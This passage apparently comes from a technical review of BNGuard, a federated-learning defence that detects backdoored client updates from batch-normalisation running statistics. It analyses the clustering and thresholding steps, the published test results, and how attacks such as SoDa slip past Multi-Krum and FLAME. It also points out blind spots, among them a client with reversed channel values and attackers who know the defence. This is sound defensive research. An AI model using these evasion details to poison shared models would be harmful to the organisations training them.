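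Long local training helps with privacy as well as detection. After dozens of batches, the server can no longer isolate the statistics of one batch and gets only an average over roughly a thousand images. That average can still reveal something about the client as a whole. A server that can tell that a client trained on digits may also be able to tell which scanner a hospital uses.

How much extra privacy clients lose depends on what the system already does. If the server already receives every client's full update, looking at the running statistics exposes nothing new. If an operator has to turn off secure aggregation or abandon FedBN to run the detector, the privacy loss could be large. Regulators may care about this too. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that model weights in a pilot with two hospital providers might expose patient information, and the project was not extended afterwards.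 Valadi and colleagues say that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning.

### A checklist before building the filter

- List the model's layers and find the first batch normalisation layer. If there is none, stop.
- Train one client for a round and compare its running mean and variance with the values the server sent. If they are identical, the statistics are frozen or the client isn't sending its own.
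- Check that the server can read each client's statistics before it combines the updates.
- Find β and the number of batches k for the client with the least data, and calculate (1 − β)^k. If much of the old value remains, correct for it or have clients train on more batches.
- Multiply the batch size by (2 − β)/β to estimate how many images the statistics represent. A few hundred may be too few to reveal a subtle shift.
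- Decide whether the server may inspect these numbers under the system's privacy rules, especially if clients hold medical images or train for only one step.

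## Turning the statistics into a decision about each client

To decide which client updates to use, BNGuard divides the clients into two groups by the running statistics of their first batch normalisation layer and treats the larger group as honest.

### BNGuard step by step

In each round, the server in the design of Xu and colleagues does the following:

1. It adds each client's update to the current global model, which gives back the client's own model: θᵢ = θ + Δᵢ.
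2. It finds the first batch normalisation layer in that model and reads the running mean and running variance of every channel.
3. It reduces these to four numbers per client: the average of the running means across channels, the variance of the running means, the average of the running variances, and the variance of the running variances.
4. It divides the clients into two groups by these four numbers, using a standard clustering algorithm called k-means.
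5. It keeps the larger group and discards the updates of the smaller one.
6. It averages the updates it kept and adds the average to the global model.

If the server discards 4 of 20 updates, each of the others counts for one sixteenth of the average instead of one twentieth. BNGuard keeps no record of earlier decisions, so a client it rejected in round 10 starts round 11 on equal terms with everyone else.

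The server needs the client's actual running statistics because the updates alone would give a different summary. Suppose the global running means in two channels are 0.2 and −0.2, and a client returns 0.3 and −0.3. The returned values have a variance of 0.09 across the two channels, but the changes, +0.1 and −0.1, have a variance of 0.01. The server can recover the client's statistics without rebuilding the rest of the model. For a first layer with 64 channels, this takes 128 additions per client, compared with about 11 million for a whole ResNet-18.

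BNGuard is fast. On CIFAR-10 it took 0.30 seconds, compared with 0.005 seconds for plain averaging and 366 seconds for DeepSight, the slowest filter in the comparison. Xu and colleagues say each step takes constant time, which can't be quite right because the work grows with the number of clients. But for 20 clients, a fraction of a second is negligible compared with the time they spend training.

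The method assumes that fewer than half the clients in each round are malicious, which means at most 9 out of 20. Random selection can violate this assumption even when fewer than half of all clients are malicious. In one of the paper's set-ups, the server picks 20 of 100 clients per round. If 20 of the 100 are malicious, they will make up at least half of those picked in only about one round in 1,500. If 45 are malicious, this will happen in about 40% of rounds.

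Even with an honest majority, the margin for error depends on the number of attackers. With 4 malicious clients out of 20, k-means would have to put 7 honest clients in the malicious group to make it the larger one. With 9 malicious clients, 2 misplaced honest clients are enough, and the server would then keep every attacker and reject most of the honest clients.

### What the four numbers catch and miss

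An example with only four channels shows what the summary retains. Here are the running means of three clients:

| Client | Running means | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.2, −0.2, 0.1, −0.1 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Shifted | 0.8, −0.8, 0.1, −0.1 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Reversed | −0.2, 0.2, −0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.025 |

The honest client's variance is (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.025. In the shifted client, two channels have moved by 0.6 in opposite directions. The average doesn't change, but the variance is 13 times as large, so BNGuard can catch this client if the honest ones all have variances near 0.025.

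The reversed client passes the check even though every one of its channels has changed sign, because its average and variance are exactly those of the honest client. The four summary numbers stay the same however the values are rearranged among the channels.

A channel-by-channel comparison would catch both clients. The distance from the honest list is 0.85 for the shifted client and 0.63 for the reversed one. Channels can be compared this way because all clients start the round from the same global model, so a given channel still has roughly the same function in each client's model.

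Foreign images are unlikely to produce a perfect reversal by accident. If 30% of a client's images are foreign, moving a running mean from 0.2 to −0.2 requires foreign values that average 1.33 below the honest ones. By the mixture formula, this gap alone adds 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.33² ≈ 0.37 to the channel's running variance. If the honest variance is 1, the new one is at least 1.07, even if the foreign values don't vary. A client with reversed means therefore escapes detection only if the summary of its running variances also happens to resemble an honest client's.

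Dilution is probably a more common problem. Suppose the running means in a 64-channel layer have an average of 0 and a variance of 0.025, and one channel's running mean moves from 0 to −0.6. The average falls to −0.009 and the variance rises to 0.031. Honest clients could easily differ by that much, even though this client could be far from all the others in the affected channel. The summary therefore suits attacks that change much of the layer, as whole foreign images can, better than attacks that change one or two channels, as a learned trigger patch might.

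Xu and colleagues use four numbers to reduce the dimension of the data and the computation it requires. The saving is small, because the full statistics of 20 clients are only 2,560 numbers. Noise is a better reason to use fewer numbers. When a program measures the distance between two clients across 128 numbers, the random differences in all of them add up and can hide a real difference in a few. *Clustering*, a guide from the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that distances tend to become inflated in very high-dimensional spaces and suggests reducing the dimension before running k-means.

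The paper never compares the four numbers with the full list of channels, so it is unclear whether using the four numbers is a good way to do this. The plots that showed honest and malicious clients in separate clusters used principal components of the running statistics themselves. Principal components can preserve differences between individual channels that the four numbers discard.

### K-means and the scale of the numbers

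K-means starts with two provisional centres. It assigns each client to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its clients, and repeats until the centres stop moving. Take five clients and only one of the four numbers, the variance of the running means:

0.022, 0.025, 0.028, 0.325, 0.330

Suppose the algorithm starts with poorly chosen centres, at 0.022 and 0.025. The client at 0.022 forms one group alone, and the other four form the second group, whose centre moves to their mean of 0.177. The clients at 0.025 and 0.028 are now nearer to the lower centre, so they move to the first group. The centres become 0.025 and 0.3275, and no more clients change groups. The server keeps the three clients in the larger group.

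K-means groups clients to minimise the total squared distance between each client and its group's centre. It can get stuck on a bad split, so programmers usually run it from several starting points and keep the best result. A more serious problem for BNGuard is that k-means combines all four numbers into one distance, even though they have different scales.

If every value in the layer doubled, the average of the running means would double. The variance of the running means and the average of the running variances would grow fourfold, and the variance of the running variances would grow sixteenfold. The number that varies most between clients dominates the distance, even if it varies for reasons unrelated to an attack.

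Suppose 4 of 20 clients are malicious and differ from the honest ones only in the variance of their running means, which is higher by 0.3. Suppose also that the variance of the running variances differs from client to client with a standard deviation of 0.5, simply because their photographs differ. If m of n clients are malicious and lie a distance d from the rest, separating them reduces the total squared distance by:

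m(n − m)/n × d² = 3.2 × 0.3² ≈ 0.29

For roughly bell-shaped variation with standard deviation s, cutting the clients in half along the unrelated number reduces it by about:

0.64 × n × s² = 0.64 × 20 × 0.5² = 3.2

K-means therefore divides the clients by an irrelevant difference in their photographs. It would separate the four attackers only if d were about twice s, or 1.0 instead of 0.3. A lone attacker would have to be about 3.7 times s away, because removing a single client reduces the total less. This fits the advice in scikit-learn's documentation to use k-means for groups of similar size.

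The usual remedy is to standardise each number by subtracting its average across clients and dividing by its standard deviation. In this example, if the honest clients' running means have nearly the same variance, the gap becomes 2.5 standard deviations and the irrelevant variation becomes 1. Separating the attackers then reduces the total by 20, compared with about 13 for the irrelevant split, so k-means finds them.

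scikit-learn's *Importance of Feature Scaling* shows how much scaling can matter, using measurements of wine. The amount of proline, an amino acid, runs up to about 1,000, while hue stays below 10, so proline largely determines the distances between wines. In another part of the example, a classifier using two principal components classified 35% of test wines correctly without scaling and 96% with it. K-means is sensitive to scale for the same reason, though that test didn't involve it.

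According to the same example, scaling can make results worse if the small-valued measurements contain only noise, because it gives them more influence. If digits mainly affect the largest of BNGuard's four numbers, leaving all four unscaled could help.

The BNGuard pseudocode applies k-means to the four raw numbers without scaling them first. Pseudocode often omits such details, so anyone reproducing the method should check for a scaling step in the code Xu and colleagues published. Either way, an engineer applying BNGuard to a new network should plot the four numbers for some honest clients to see whether one dominates.

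### The choice of layer

Xu and colleagues ran a component study, in which they changed one part of BNGuard at a time. Four of the 20 clients were malicious and used the attack that keeps their updates close to honest ones in size and direction. In the non-IID tests, clients had different mixes of classes. Each cell below gives the honest acceptance rate followed by the malicious acceptance rate:

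| Layers used, with k-means | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | CIFAR-100, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% / 0.75% | 98.9% / 1.25% | 98.8% / 2.5% |
| Middle | 71.2% / 41.25% | 65.8% / 49.25% | 63.6% / 64.25% |
| Last | 60.6% / 79.75% | 80.9% / 74.25% | 78.9% / 10.75% |
| All | 97.9% / 3.75% | 59.4% / 85% | 60.8% / 71% |

The first layer works much better than the others in all three settings. On CIFAR-100, filtering with the middle layer is nearly equivalent to choosing clients at random, since it accepts about 64% of both honest and malicious clients.

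Using all the layers gives the filter more information, but it can do worse than no filter. On IID data it nearly works, accepting 3.75% of malicious updates. On non-IID CIFAR-10 it accepts 85% of the malicious updates and only 59% of the honest ones. In an average round, it accepts 9.5 honest clients and 3.4 malicious ones, which raises the attackers' share of the averaged updates from 20% to 26%.

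Differences in clients' classes probably explain part of this. Deeper layers respond more to what an image shows, so a client with mostly cats and a client with mostly trucks can return very different statistics even if both are honest. K-means may then divide the clients by their classes and leave the attackers in the larger group. The first layer responds to simple features such as edges and colours, which should differ less between classes. But it has only 64 of the roughly 4,800 channels in a ResNet-18, so the other layers can easily outweigh it.

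But this can't be the whole explanation, because the middle and last layers also did badly on IID data, where every client has a similar mix of classes. Xu and colleagues argue that each layer's nonlinear processing progressively obscures the difference between digits and photographs. Neither explanation easily accounts for the last layer's much better result on CIFAR-100, where it accepted 10.75% of malicious updates.

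Deep layers may still contain the information in a form that BNGuard can't use. The linear classifier that distinguished Caltech-256 from Bing images also succeeded with deep layers, but it used every channel's statistics and was trained on labelled examples. BNGuard uses only the summary numbers and has no labels showing which clients are malicious. The component study is therefore good evidence for using the first layer within BNGuard, but weaker evidence that deeper layers are useless to any detector.

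### DBSCAN and MeanShift

The component study also replaced k-means with DBSCAN and then with MeanShift, while keeping the first layer. DBSCAN builds clusters from dense regions. A client with enough neighbours within a set distance, called eps, is a core client, and core clients within eps of each other join the same cluster. A client that is not within eps of any core client is an outlier. MeanShift repeatedly moves candidate centres towards the densest nearby area until they stop moving. Both algorithms find the number of clusters from the data, whereas k-means requires the user to choose it.

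| Clustering method, with the first layer | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | CIFAR-100, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 100% / 0.75% | 98.9% / 1.25% | 98.8% / 2.5% |
| DBSCAN | 99.7% / 0% | 94% / 0% | 99.7% / 36% |
| MeanShift | 100% / 0.75% | 97.8% / 0.5% | 98% / 1.5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the choice of clustering method doesn't significantly affect BNGuard's performance. Their results support this for MeanShift but not for DBSCAN. DBSCAN rejected every malicious update on CIFAR-10 but accepted 36% of malicious updates on CIFAR-100. On average, it accepted 12% of malicious updates, eight times the rate for k-means.

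An eps that was too large could explain this. According to the scikit-learn documentation, users usually can't leave eps at its default, and too large a value merges nearby clusters and eventually puts all the data into one. The CIFAR-100 test used a larger network, ResNet-34, whose statistics may have had a different scale, so an eps that worked on CIFAR-10 could have been too large. The percentages are consistent with a run of 100 rounds. If DBSCAN had put all the clients into one cluster in 36 of those rounds and caught every attacker in the rest, its malicious acceptance rate would have been exactly 36%. The paper doesn't give the value of eps or the results by round, so this is only a guess.

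MeanShift accepted fewer malicious updates than k-means on average, 0.92% compared with 1.50%. If each test ran for 100 rounds, MeanShift accepted 11 of 1,200 malicious updates and k-means accepted 18, while MeanShift rejected 67 of 4,800 honest updates and k-means rejected 37. These differences are too small to show that either method is better. MeanShift has the practical advantage that it can put all the clients in one cluster, whereas k-means with two groups will normally reject somebody even when no attackers are present. The component study did not test this advantage, because every round had attackers in it. MeanShift also has a setting to choose, the size of the area it searches.

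### Thresholds based on the median

A server can also do without clustering by estimating what a typical client looks like and rejecting any client that is too far from it. The mean and standard deviation are unreliable for this because attackers distort both. Suppose 16 clients return the same value and 4 attackers return another, at a distance d. The mean moves 0.2d towards the attackers and the standard deviation becomes 0.4d, so the attackers are 0.8d / 0.4d = 2 standard deviations from the mean. A rule that rejects clients beyond three standard deviations would therefore never catch them, however large d is.

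The median is much harder to distort. The five clients in the k-means example have values of 0.022, 0.025, 0.028, 0.325 and 0.330, so the median is 0.028. Their distances from it are 0.006, 0.003, 0, 0.297 and 0.302, and the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 0.006. The two attackers are about 50 MADs from the median and the honest clients are at most 1, so almost any threshold separates them, even though 40% of the clients are malicious.

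Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *TinyGuard*, use such a threshold on other properties of client updates. They reduce each update to a "fingerprint", which includes its overall size, the share of that size in each layer, the proportion of values close to zero, and how much of the update sits in its largest values. The server takes the median of each property across clients and measures each client's distance s from this median fingerprint. It then calculates:

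score = (s − median of all s) / MAD of all s

The server rejects clients whose score is above a threshold, which is the median of the scores plus λ times their MAD. Because the scores always have a median of 0 and a MAD of 1, the threshold equals λ. The recommended values of λ are between 2 and 3.5.

If honest clients' distances followed a bell curve, one standard deviation would be about 1.48 MADs, so a threshold of λ = 3 would be only about two standard deviations. The server would then reject about 2% of honest clients in each round, or roughly one every three rounds if there were 16 of them. A threshold of three standard deviations would need λ ≈ 4.4.

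Mahdavi and colleagues tested four attacks with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious: random noise, reversed updates, updates multiplied by five, and wrong labels. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, main-task accuracy averaged 96.7% with TinyGuard and 95.9% with trimmed mean, an older defence that discards the most extreme values for each weight. Trimmed mean did slightly better on average with small vision transformers, for example 77.5% compared with 74.9% on MNIST. They did not test backdoors, which they list among the attacks that still need testing.

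It's hard to tell how well the threshold itself worked. The paper gives a detection precision of about 0.80, which normally means one in five rejected clients was honest. Raising λ from 2.5 to 10 hardly changed this figure, although a looser threshold should reject fewer honest clients. A filter that rejected nobody would also classify 80% of these clients correctly, so the figure means little without the number of rejections. Accuracy in these follow-up tests was only 68%, compared with 95% for the same kind of attack in the main MNIST test, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

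Mahdavi and colleagues also tested an attacker who had full knowledge of the defence and searched for an update that looked honest but pointed in a harmful direction. When the attacker put more weight on looking honest, the update's similarity to the harmful direction fell from 0.33 to 0.07, where 1 is a perfect match. They conclude that it is mathematically impossible for an attacker to be both stealthy and effective. That conclusion is too strong to draw from one search method, but the result suggests that the fingerprint makes some attacks harder.

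TinyGuard also seems to have a scaling problem. One of its measures of an update's size is the sum of the update's absolute values, which can be hundreds of times larger than the other properties. The method doesn't rescale the properties before measuring distance, so this sum may determine most rejections.

Testing each property separately avoids the problem. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025), also by Xu, Zhang and Hu, does this in a defence that inspects the direction of updates. The defence subtracts the median from each property, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a separate cut-off. However, attackers still inflate the standard deviation. In the example with 4 attackers out of 20, they would score 2.5 however far they were from the other clients, so the cut-off has to be lower than 2.5. Dividing by the MAD instead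 would remove this limit.

A server could apply the same kind of test to BNGuard's four numbers, or to each of the 128 running statistics in a 64-channel first layer. Testing every channel would catch the reversed client, whose running mean is −0.2 in a channel where the honest clients have 0.2. It would also give honest clients more chances to fail. If an honest client has a 0.1% chance of failing each test and the tests are independent, it has a 0.4% chance of failing at least one of four but a 12% chance of failing at least one of 128. The server would need to raise the threshold, or reject a client only when several channels have unusual values. Nobody appears to have tried median-based tests on running statistics, so there are no published thresholds to start from.

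## What the published tests of BNGuard found

Xu and colleagues tested BNGuard against one family of attacks, which they designed themselves. BNGuard rejected at least 96% of malicious updates in every published test of its standard design, except those using one small network. No independent replication appears to exist, and the tests omit several conditions a real server could face.

### The attack and the filters that miss it

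Xu and colleagues argue that whole foreign images, such as the handwritten digits in their attack, are more practical triggers than patches. A road crew may peel a strange sticker off a stop sign, but nobody will remove a tree or a house number beside the road. That is true, but a house number can only act as a trigger if the car's software passes it to the sign classifier.

The attack is easy to stop when it isn't disguised. Multi-Krum, an older filter, measures the straight-line distance between every pair of client models and keeps the models with the smallest total distance to the others. FLAME groups models by the angle between them, discards the outliers and adds random noise to the rest. On CIFAR-10, these filters accepted only about 5% of the malicious updates.

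The stealthier version, SoDa, adds the two penalties that keep a malicious model close to an honest one in distance and direction. The table gives each filter's honest acceptance rate followed by its malicious acceptance rate:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Multi-Krum | FLAME |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign images only | 61.1% / 5.5% | 71.0% / 4.5% |
| With the distance penalty | 47.1% / 61.75% | 59.5% / 20.75% |
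| With the direction penalty | 50.3% / 29.0% | 56.3% / 71.75% |
| SoDa (both penalties) | 47.4% / 60.5% | 60.7% / 63.25% |

Each penalty works best against the filter that measures the same thing, and SoDa evades both filters. Judging by the percentages, Multi-Krum kept 10 of the 20 clients per round under SoDa. Picking 10 at random would have accepted half the malicious updates, and Multi-Krum accepted more than that. FLAME kept about 12 clients, of whom 2.5 were malicious, so malicious updates made up 21% of the average, compared with 20% when the server doesn't filter.

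These filters fail because honest clients also differ from one another. Suppose each honest update lies at distance 1 from the average honest update, in a direction unrelated to the others. Any two honest updates are then √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. A malicious update with an additional shift of 0.3 in another unrelated direction is √2.09 ≈ 1.45 from the honest ones, which is about 2% more. Honest updates can easily vary by more than 2% in size, which would hide the difference. If all the attackers make the same shift, it cancels out when their updates are compared with each other, so they are no further apart than honest updates are.

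BNGuard relies on the fact that a change can be large in the 128 running statistics of a first layer even when it is tiny in a comparison of 11 million weights.

### The set-up and the older defences

The main experiments use the same ResNets as the component study. Four of the 20 clients are malicious, and MNIST digits replace 30% of the photographs held by those four.

Xu and colleagues create label skew with Dirichlet sampling, a standard way of dividing a dataset unevenly at random. A large value of its one setting, α, gives every client a similar mix of classes, while a small value gives a few clients most of the images of any one class. If the sampling splits each class separately among 20 clients, the expected sum of the clients' squared shares of a class is (α + 1) / (20α + 1). This is 0.113 at α = 0.7, equivalent to about 9 clients holding equal shares, and 0.367 at α = 0.1, equivalent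 to fewer than 3. The paper's non-IID tests use α = 0.5 by default.

Xu and colleagues first ran SoDa against plain averaging and eight older defences. They also included perfect filtering, in which the experimenter removes the malicious clients by hand. The table shows main-task accuracy followed by attack success rate:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% / 99.03% | 71.1% / 97.63% |
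| Multi-Krum | 90.9% / 99.98% | 66.5% / 99.89% |
| FLAME | 91.2% / 99.86% | 64.8% / 99.91% |
| RFA | 85.6% / 66.92% | 54.2% / 78.14% |
| Perfect filtering | 91.1% / 5.86% | 69.5% / 0.00% |

The attack success rate was above 99% against each of the other five defences. RFA, which replaces the average with a kind of median, did somewhat better but lost 17 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100.

Perfect filtering also lowers accuracy slightly, by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on CIFAR-100. Ordinary photographs make up 70% of the malicious clients' training data, and the global model doesn't benefit from them when the server rejects those clients' updates.

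This comparison doesn't include BNGuard, and the paper doesn't state whether the clients' data were IID. BNGuard's results come from separate tests, most of which have no perfect-filtering baseline.

### How to read an attack success rate

The chance level, averaged over all classes, is about 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 1% on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. A particular class can receive far more or fewer of the digits, depending on which class's learned features they most resemble. This is why the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 5.86% even when no malicious update reached the global model.

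A clean model could produce an attack success rate of 2% or 8% on CIFAR-10, so the lower rate is no better than the higher one. For the same reason, rates near zero on CIFAR-100 don't mean that BNGuard filters malicious updates better on that dataset. In the non-IID component study, it accepted 2.5% of malicious updates on CIFAR-100 and 1.25% on CIFAR-10.

The malicious acceptance rate measures the filter more directly, but attack success isn't proportional to it. In one test on traffic signs, Multi-Krum accepted 20.5% of malicious updates and the attack succeeded only 12% of the time. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, it accepted 44% and the attack succeeded 99.98% of the time. A few accepted updates may do no lasting harm if honest updates outweigh them in later rounds.

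### Label skew

BNGuard kept attack success close to chance at all three levels of skew that Xu and colleagues tested. Each cell again shows main-task accuracy and then attack success:

| Skew | BNGuard, CIFAR-10 | FLAME, CIFAR-10 | BNGuard, CIFAR-100 | FLAME, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (α = 0.7) | 89.41% / 6.74% | 87.26% / 99.98% | 67.71% / 0.00% | 63.49% / 100.00% |
| Medium (α = 0.3) | 88.14% / 7.90% | 86.75% / 99.11% | 66.07% / 0.00% | 61.31% / 99.94% |
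| Strong (α = 0.1) | 72.20% / 8.72% | 75.91% / 99.47% | 58.65% / 0.12% | 50.86% / 99.99% |

With BNGuard, attack success averaged 7.79% on CIFAR-10 and 0.04% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94% and 96% with Multi-Krum. RLR was the only older defence that stopped the attack in any of these tests. It reverses the update for weights on which too few clients agree about the direction of change. On CIFAR-10 with mild skew, it reduced attack success to 0.03%, but the model's accuracy was only 74%.

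BNGuard's advantage in accuracy is less clear. On CIFAR-100, it was more accurate than FLAME at every level of skew. On CIFAR-10, it was 3.7 points less accurate than FLAME under strong skew but more accurate at the other two levels, so their averages were nearly equal, at 83.25% for BNGuard and 83.31% for FLAME.

The loss has at least two possible explanations. When the equivalent of fewer than three clients holds most of a class, rejecting four malicious clients can remove many of the ordinary photographs of that class, even with a perfect filter. BNGuard may also have rejected honest clients with unusual data. The paper doesn't report what share of honest clients BNGuard accepted at this level of skew, or how a perfect filter would have performed, so we can't tell which effect mattered more. An operator would still prefer BNGuard's model to FLAME's, which was slightly more accurate but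 had a working backdoor.

### Fewer foreign images

An attacker can try to be less noticeable by using fewer foreign images. Xu and colleagues varied the foreign share of each malicious client's data from 10% to 70%. BNGuard kept attack success low throughout, according to a chart comparing it with Multi-Krum, FLAME and RFA. These older defences did worst at low foreign shares, where the SoDa attack succeeded completely.

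In the earlier example channel, 10% foreign images move the running mean only a third as far as 30% do, and the variance a little under half as far. BNGuard can evidently detect shifts smaller than those that 30% foreign images produce.

But the tests go no lower than 10%, and at that share the attack still succeeded completely against the other defences. An attacker could probably use a smaller share and still plant the backdoor. Nobody knows at what share BNGuard would begin to miss the attack, or whether the attack would stop working first.

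### A hundred clients

Xu and colleagues also divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, with the server picking 20 in each round. On IID data, all three filters worked, and BNGuard improved little on the older two. Multi-Krum accepted 1.9% of malicious updates, FLAME 1.2% and BNGuard 0.6%, and attack success was between 8% and 10% with all three. They suggest that clients with little data overfit to it, which makes malicious models easier to distinguish.

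On non-IID data, the older filters failed again. Attack success was nearly 100% with Multi-Krum and FLAME, and 9.8% with BNGuard, which accepted 3.5% of malicious updates. Main-task accuracy with BNGuard was 81.7%, slightly above the 81.0% with perfect filtering. The difference is probably noise, or comes from the ordinary photographs held by the few malicious clients that BNGuard accepted.

### Other images, networks and versions of the attack

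The remaining tests each changed one part of the set-up. The results below are for BNGuard, with attack success followed by malicious acceptance:

| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign images from Fashion-MNIST | 9.91% / 1.00% | 0.00% / 3.50% |
| Foreign images from SVHN | 0.14% / 1.25% | 0.02% / 3.25% |
| SoDa, first cheaper version | 8.11% / 0.75% | 0.00% / 3.50% |
| SoDa, second cheaper version | 4.27% / 0.75% | 0.00% / 3.75% |
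| DenseNet-121 network | 2.02% / 0.50% | 0.00% / 0.25% |
| VGG16 network | 2.52% / 0.00% | 0.00% / 1.00% |
| MobileNetV2 network | 13.31% / 8.75% | 0.00% / 7.25% |

The SVHN result matters most because SVHN's colour photographs of house numbers are much closer to ordinary training images than MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are. Those two datasets consist of grey shapes on a plain black background, so their pixel statistics are very different from those of photographs. BNGuard detected the SVHN images about as reliably as the grey ones, which suggests that it doesn't rely on the foreign images being black and white, though the SVHN images still all show one kind of object.

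The cheaper versions of SoDa save the attacker some training time within each round. They made almost no difference to BNGuard.

Xu and colleagues also tested BNGuard on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. When the foreign images came from Fashion-MNIST, BNGuard accepted no malicious updates and attack success was 2.3%. GTSRB has 43 classes, so the average class would receive 2.3% of the foreign images by chance. When the foreign images came from SVHN, BNGuard accepted 1.5% of the malicious updates and attack success was 5.1%. Multi-Krum and FLAME accepted about 90% or more of the malicious updates with SVHN, and attack success was above 93%.

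MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, gave the weakest results. An acceptance rate of 8.75% means that an average of 0.35 of the four malicious updates were accepted per round. Over 100 rounds, if the test lasted that long, that could be 35 rounds in which one attacker's update was accepted, or about 9 in which all four were. The 13.3% attack success rate might include the effect of a partial backdoor, or it might be what a clean MobileNetV2 would score on digits. The paper has no perfect-filtering result for this network to compare it with.

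The paper doesn't explain why MobileNetV2 is harder to protect. MobileNetV2's first layer normally has 32 channels, half as many as ResNet-18's, so BNGuard's four summary numbers average over fewer channels and may be noisier. The cause is worth investigating because MobileNetV2 was designed for mobile devices, and phones are one of the main places federated learning is used.

### Conditions missing from the tests

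The paper reports no BNGuard results for the following conditions:

- 45% malicious clients. Xu and colleagues ran SoDa at this level against the eight older defences, and it succeeded at least 99.5% of the time against all but two of them. BNGuard should in principle work with any honest majority, but they didn't publish a test of it with more than 20% malicious clients.
- Rounds without an attack. The paper gives attack-free accuracy for the older defences, such as 90.9% for FLAME on CIFAR-10 compared with 91.9% for plain averaging, but not for BNGuard.
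- Patch triggers. Every trigger was a whole foreign image.
- Feature shift, where honest clients' images look different because of their cameras or scanners. The clients' ordinary images in each test came from one dataset, and only the mix of classes differed.
- An attacker who knows about BNGuard. The threat model assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the server's defence, so SoDa makes no attempt to hide the running statistics.
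- Other ways of disguising an update. Xu and colleagues combined foreign images with four older attack methods and tested these on Multi-Krum and FLAME only. One of them, A Little Is Enough, got at least 98% of its updates past Multi-Krum.

The paper gives BNGuard's honest acceptance rate only in the component study, where it was at least 98.8%. It also reports no repeated runs or error bars, so readers can't tell how much the results would change with another random split of the data.

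### Later comparisons

Newer papers have tested several of these conditions, but on other defences. The closest set-up is in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which also used 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, and trained a VGG16 network with batch normalisation on strongly skewed CIFAR-100 data. Its six attacks used patch triggers. Multi-Krum stopped only the attack that inflates its updates, and the other five succeeded more than 93% of the time.

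Their tests of the direction-inspecting defence, which Xu, Zhang and Hu published in the same year as BNGuard, show why repeated runs matter. Against a simple patch attack, average attack success was 33.7%, with a standard deviation of 46.8 points. Three runs in which the defence failed completely once and succeeded completely twice would produce almost exactly those figures. Anyone who had tested it only once would probably have concluded that it worked.

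Kim and colleagues propose a different kind of detector. The server keeps ten clean images, trains each client's model to do worse on them, and rejects clients whose error rises unusually fast. The average attack success rate across the six attacks was 0.53%, but it was 26% with the same settings on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, so a good result on one network doesn't guarantee the same on another.

Kim and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence. These attackers failed as long as the ten images stayed secret, but one who had the exact images and could adjust both the size and direction of the update succeeded 95% of the time. BNGuard has not been tested against such attackers. The two methods use different evidence, because Kim and colleagues replace each client's running statistics with the global model's before measuring anything. A server could run both. BNGuard has the advantage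 of needing no images.

*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) compares ten methods against larger groups of attackers, with 30% to 50% of clients malicious. BNGuard isn't one of the ten. On Fashion-MNIST with a patch trigger, Multi-Krum kept attack success between 3% and 11%, even though it failed against most of the patch attacks in Kim's tests. How well a filter works can therefore depend heavily on the dataset and the details of the attack.

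FLAME's record is also mixed. Li and Dai's *BackdoorIndicator* reports that existing defences perform inconsistently, especially when malicious updates are statistically close to honest ones. In one of its settings, the backdoor worked more than 80% of the time despite FLAME. These findings, which come from different attacks, support Xu and colleagues' general claim about older filters.

*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method for language models. These models' normalisation layers have no running statistics, so the method uses changes in the layers' learned scale and shift during training. With 200 clients, 40% of them training on wrong target words, it produced better language models than six older methods in each of three network designs, averaged over three runs. The attack left the inputs unchanged, so the signal came from the training process rather than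 from unusual inputs. Like the BNGuard tests, the FedLNS tests did not include attackers who imitate honest clients' normalisation layers.

*DoBlock*, presented by Tan, Li and colleagues at the AAAI conference in 2026, addresses feature shift. In one test, clients held digits from four sources, including MNIST and SVHN. Attack success averaged 99% with Multi-Krum and 96% with FLAME. It averaged 62% and 35% with two other defences by the BNGuard team, but both lowered main-task accuracy by about 20 percentage points or more compared with plain averaging. The test did not include BNGuard. It would have been a difficult case for BNGuard because honest clients held MNIST and SVHN data, which were the foreign sources in BNGuard's own tests.

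*Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) is the only later paper that appears to cite the BNGuard work, and it doesn't test BNGuard either. It argues that corner patches and out-of-distribution patterns are unlikely to arise in practice, so defences tested only on them look safer than they are. This contradicts Xu and colleagues' argument that foreign images are a realistic threat. Both views could be right for different systems, because a classifier that accepts any image from the internet will receive far more foreign images than one that receives only cropped photographs of faces.

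Herath and colleagues used natural-looking triggers instead, such as sunglasses on a face in a task about hair colour. Two of eight clients were malicious. With a ResNet-18, their attack succeeded 84.5% of the time against Multi-Krum and 60% against FLAME. On traffic signs, where the trigger was a small blue cap above a stop sign, it succeeded more than 98% of the time against both defences. The edited images are still ordinary photographs of faces and signs, so they should change first-layer statistics much less than handwritten digits do.

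## When the filter rejects honest clients or misses malicious ones

Running statistics show that a client's data differ from other clients', but not why. The filter can therefore reject an honest hospital with an unusual scanner and accept a malicious client whose images look ordinary. BNGuard also depends on an honest majority in every round and on clients reporting their statistics truthfully.

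### Honest clients with different equipment

Feature shift can occur even when clients have the same mix of classes. Li and colleagues, who proposed FedBN, give the example of hospitals that treat similar mixes of cancers but whose radiology images look different. Pathology laboratories can differ in both class mix and image appearance, according to *FedHisto-PAST* (2026), a paper on classifying lung tissue.

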